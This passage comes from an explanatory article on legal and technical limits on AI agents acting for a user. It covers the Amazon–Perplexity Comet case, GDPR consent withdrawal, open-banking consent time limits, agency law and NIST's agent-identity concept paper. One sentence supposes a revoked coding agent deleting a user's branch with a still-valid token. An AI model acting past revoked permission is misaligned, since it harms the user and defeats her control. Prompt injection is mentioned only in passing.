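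The ruling also does little for Ana herself. In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. If Ana is the one who accesses the site, she is also the one who agreed to its terms. Goldman sees a real conflict, because people can't reasonably research their permission to visit every website, but Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website operators need some power to exclude attackers.

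On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (21 September 2026). Its amended complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The hacking claims could return if new evidence changes the court's understanding of how Comet works.

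That weekend Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use what people put in its secure storage without seeing their passwords. Amazon didn't need a court order to block Muse, so a platform that can detect a client can usually block it, however the law on permission develops.

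OAuth avoids much of this conflict. A company that runs an authorization server has chosen to offer access, so Ana's token reflects the company's permission as well as hers. The company can still refuse to register a client she wants to use, and OAuth gives her no way to override that refusal.

### How long consent lasts and how it ends

Even if the platform cooperates, the law may limit how long Ana's consent lasts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no expiry date, but Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. If Ana connected her scheduler with one click, a developer would break this rule by making her write to customer support to disconnect it.

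The GDPR applies to developers of AI clients whenever they process personal data within its territorial reach. But the right to withdraw consent under Article 7(3) applies only if the developer relies on consent as its legal basis. The developer may instead rely on its contract with Ana, and her click on an OAuth screen doesn't determine which basis it uses. Employers can rarely rely on their employees' consent, because EU regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. Ana's mailbox also contains other people's personal data, and she can't consent for them.

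Revoking a token does not erase data the developer already holds. If Ana withdraws her consent, she can require the developer to erase that data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. Processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful.

Financial regulators have gone further and set time limits, because open banking lets customers share account data with outside companies for long periods.

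| Regime | Time limit | How the user renews | Dashboard duty | Does it cover AI clients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | None | No renewal | None | Yes, when their developers process personal data within its reach |
| EU open banking | 180 days between sign-ins at the bank | Signs in at the bank again | Not yet | Only as regulated account information services |
| UK open banking | 90 days | Confirms consent with the outside company | Through industry standards | Only as regulated account information services |
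| Australia's Consumer Data Right | 12 months, or up to seven years for some business consents | Gives consent again | Both the data holder and the recipient | Only through an accredited company |
| US section 1033 rule | One year | Authorizes the company again | None, but revoking must be as easy as authorizing | Only when they seek the financial data it covers |

The EU and UK limits began as the same rule, which required customers to sign in at their bank again every 90 days. The EU extended the period to 180 days in 2023. This period limits how long a company can keep reading the account without a new sign-in, but doesn't set when the customer's consent expires. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that requires banks to provide a dashboard of permissions, but its duties don't apply yet.

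In 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority kept the 90-day renewal period but changed where customers renew access. They now confirm it with the company that reads their data, and one confirmation can cover accounts at several banks. If a customer doesn't confirm, the company must stop collecting the data.

The difference would matter to someone with as many connections as Ana. If both rules applied to her three clients and four tools, she would face about

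EU: 12 pairs × 365/180 ≈ 24 sign-ins a year

UK: 3 clients × 365/90 ≈ 12 confirmations a year

The UK method is easier on the user and less likely to get her into the habit of approving everything. But it relies on the client to ask whether it should keep its own access. A regulator can punish a bank-data company that misreports the answer, but nobody licenses schedulers.

Australia requires both the bank and the data recipient to provide a dashboard, so a customer can stop the sharing at the bank even if the recipient's app no longer works. The recipient must also send reminders during a long consent and must normally delete or de-identify data it no longer needs. Of these regimes, Australia's comes closest to giving Ana a single place to check and end her grants, although each company still runs its own page.

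The US limit is part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's section 1033 rule, which is mostly not in effect. The bureau issued the rule in October 2024 and then decided to reconsider it, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it during the reconsideration. The statute behind the rule gives data rights to a consumer and to an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. When the bureau reopened the rule, it asked who counts as a representative, and a narrow answer could exclude many software companies.

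None of the financial regimes covers Ana's mail, calendar, files or code. A budgeting client that handles bank data could fall under them, whether or not it uses AI. The regimes also limit access to fixed periods, which can outlast the task.

### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose Ana's human assistant has booked rooms at the same hotel for a year, and she has paid every bill. If she dismisses him without telling the hotel and he books another room the next day, she may well have to pay for it.

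Agency law, which governs people who act for others, explains why. The assistant had *actual authority* while he could reasonably believe that Ana wanted him to make bookings. He had *apparent authority* while something she had said or done gave the hotel reason to believe that he was acting for her. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US common law, says that ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the hotel can no longer reasonably believe that he acts for her, most obviously because someone has told it that he no longer does.

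Technical revocation doesn't solve this problem. If Ana's scheduler made the bookings by email, she could cancel its grants at all four tools without the hotel finding out. The hotel never checked a token and relied instead on a year of bookings that Ana had honoured. A message the scheduler had already queued, or one from an impostor, would look the same as the earlier ones. So when Ana stops using a client that has dealt with outsiders, she needs to tell those people as well as the authorization servers.

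A self-contained access token that still works after revocation differs from apparent authority in several ways, although in both cases someone who hasn't learned of the revocation carries on as before. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent, much as the Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant. The scheduler therefore has no authority of its own to lose. Without relying on apparent authority, a court might still hold Ana to the booking by treating the scheduler's message as hers, and most US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract without a person reviewing it.

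Apparent authority also depends on what another person could reasonably believe. A calendar server accepts a valid signature whether or not it would be reasonable to believe the agent has authority. If the server's operator could have checked a status list in a few milliseconds and chose not to, Ana has a good argument that the operator shouldn't benefit from its ignorance, though the law on this is unsettled. Apparent authority exists to protect people who relied on an agent. If a revoked coding agent deletes Ana's branch with a token that hasn't expired, no outsider has made a deal relying on the agent, and the doctrine doesn't help Ana.

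Human agents also have legal duties. The dismissed assistant knows he must stop acting for Ana, and she can sue him if he doesn't. Software can't owe her loyalty or pay damages, so she would have to seek compensation from its developer, whose terms may limit what she can recover.

### NIST's concept paper

The US government's most direct work on these questions is a concept paper that NIST published in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations of security technology with companies. In this non-binding paper, NIST only proposes a project and asks the public what the project should cover.

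Many of its questions also arise in Ana's setup. NIST asks what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should be permanent or last only for a task. MCP's OAuth flow leaves this open. NIST also asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to handle authorization when an agent acts on a person's behalf. Other questions include how to manage and revoke agents' keys, keep records that link an action to the human who authorized it, and limit the damage from prompt injection.

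Companies already use most of the standards NIST lists. These include MCP, OAuth 2.0 and 2.1, and OpenID Connect, which adds user sign-in to OAuth. The list also includes SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own identities, and SCIM, which keeps user accounts consistent across services. NIST adds its own Next Generation Access Control, a method for writing access policies, and its guidance on digital identity and on "zero trust" networks, which check each request instead of trusting everything inside the company.

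The proposed examples concern agents inside organisations, such as office assistants and coding agents. These cases are easier because one employer can manage the identities and policies. A consumer who uses three clients from three companies has no administrator to do this for her, and in a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity, the platform's owner doesn't want the agent there.

NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April 2026. The month the paper came out, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agent security and identity and support for industry standards. A project at the cybersecurity centre normally goes on to recruit companies, build a working example from their products and publish a practice guide. That guide would be voluntary too, unless a regulator or a large customer, such as a federal agency, made it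 a condition of doing business.
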